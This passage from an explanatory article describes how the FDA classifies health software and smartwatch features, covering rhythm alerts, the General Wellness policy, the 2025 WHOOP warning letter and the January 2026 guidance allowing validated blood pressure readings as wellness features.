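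The FDA's examples are similar to the rhythm alert. One program analyses five successive gaps between heartbeats from a portable heart monitor, identifies a possible irregularity and recommends further tests. The FDA classes it as a device, even though it doesn't name a disease. The FDA also classes an insulin bolus calculator as a device, because it serves a patient and supports an urgent decision.

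If a product counts as a medical device, its maker may have to get the FDA's permission before selling it and report certain harms and malfunctions afterwards, although the agency doesn't enforce these rules for some low-risk software. This oversight may get a faulty model corrected, but it doesn't entitle the woman to a review of her own alert. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and it states that it creates no rights for any person.

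### When a watch counts as a wellness product

Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product that only tracks exercise or sleep trends can be a low-risk wellness product. The agency doesn't intend to check whether such products meet the rules for medical devices, including the rule on reporting harms. If the watch keeps logging bicycle rides as walks, the cyclist's practical option is to complain to the maker.

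A watch that screens for a disease or sends alerts to help manage one falls outside this policy. A wellness product may still notify its user that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but the notice can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal, include a clinical threshold or recommend treatment. It also can't be part of continuous monitoring to manage a condition.

These conditions stop makers from selling a diagnosis as lifestyle advice, but they also give makers that want to avoid device rules a reason to leave out facts that would help a user judge a notice. "You may wish to see a health professional" could be acceptable on a wellness product, but the second level of the rhythm alert, which explains that uneven beats can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, would not be.

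The FDA's handling of blood pressure features shows how much depends on the maker's claims. In July 2025, the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable fitness tracker, about its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature. The National Law Review reports that the FDA objected to claims about daily estimates and "medical grade" insights. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 guidance on general wellness devices*, the FDA announced in September 2025 that blood pressure devices needed its authorisation and did not qualify as wellness products.

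The FDA's January 2026 guidance changed this position. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes the update as a partial answer to unclear rules for wearables. A wrist device can now show blood pressure as a wellness product if the maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims. Two watches could therefore show the same reading under different rules. A user who doubts her reading should look up whether the FDA has authorised that feature, because the agency doesn't plan to check whether makers of wellness features report harms.
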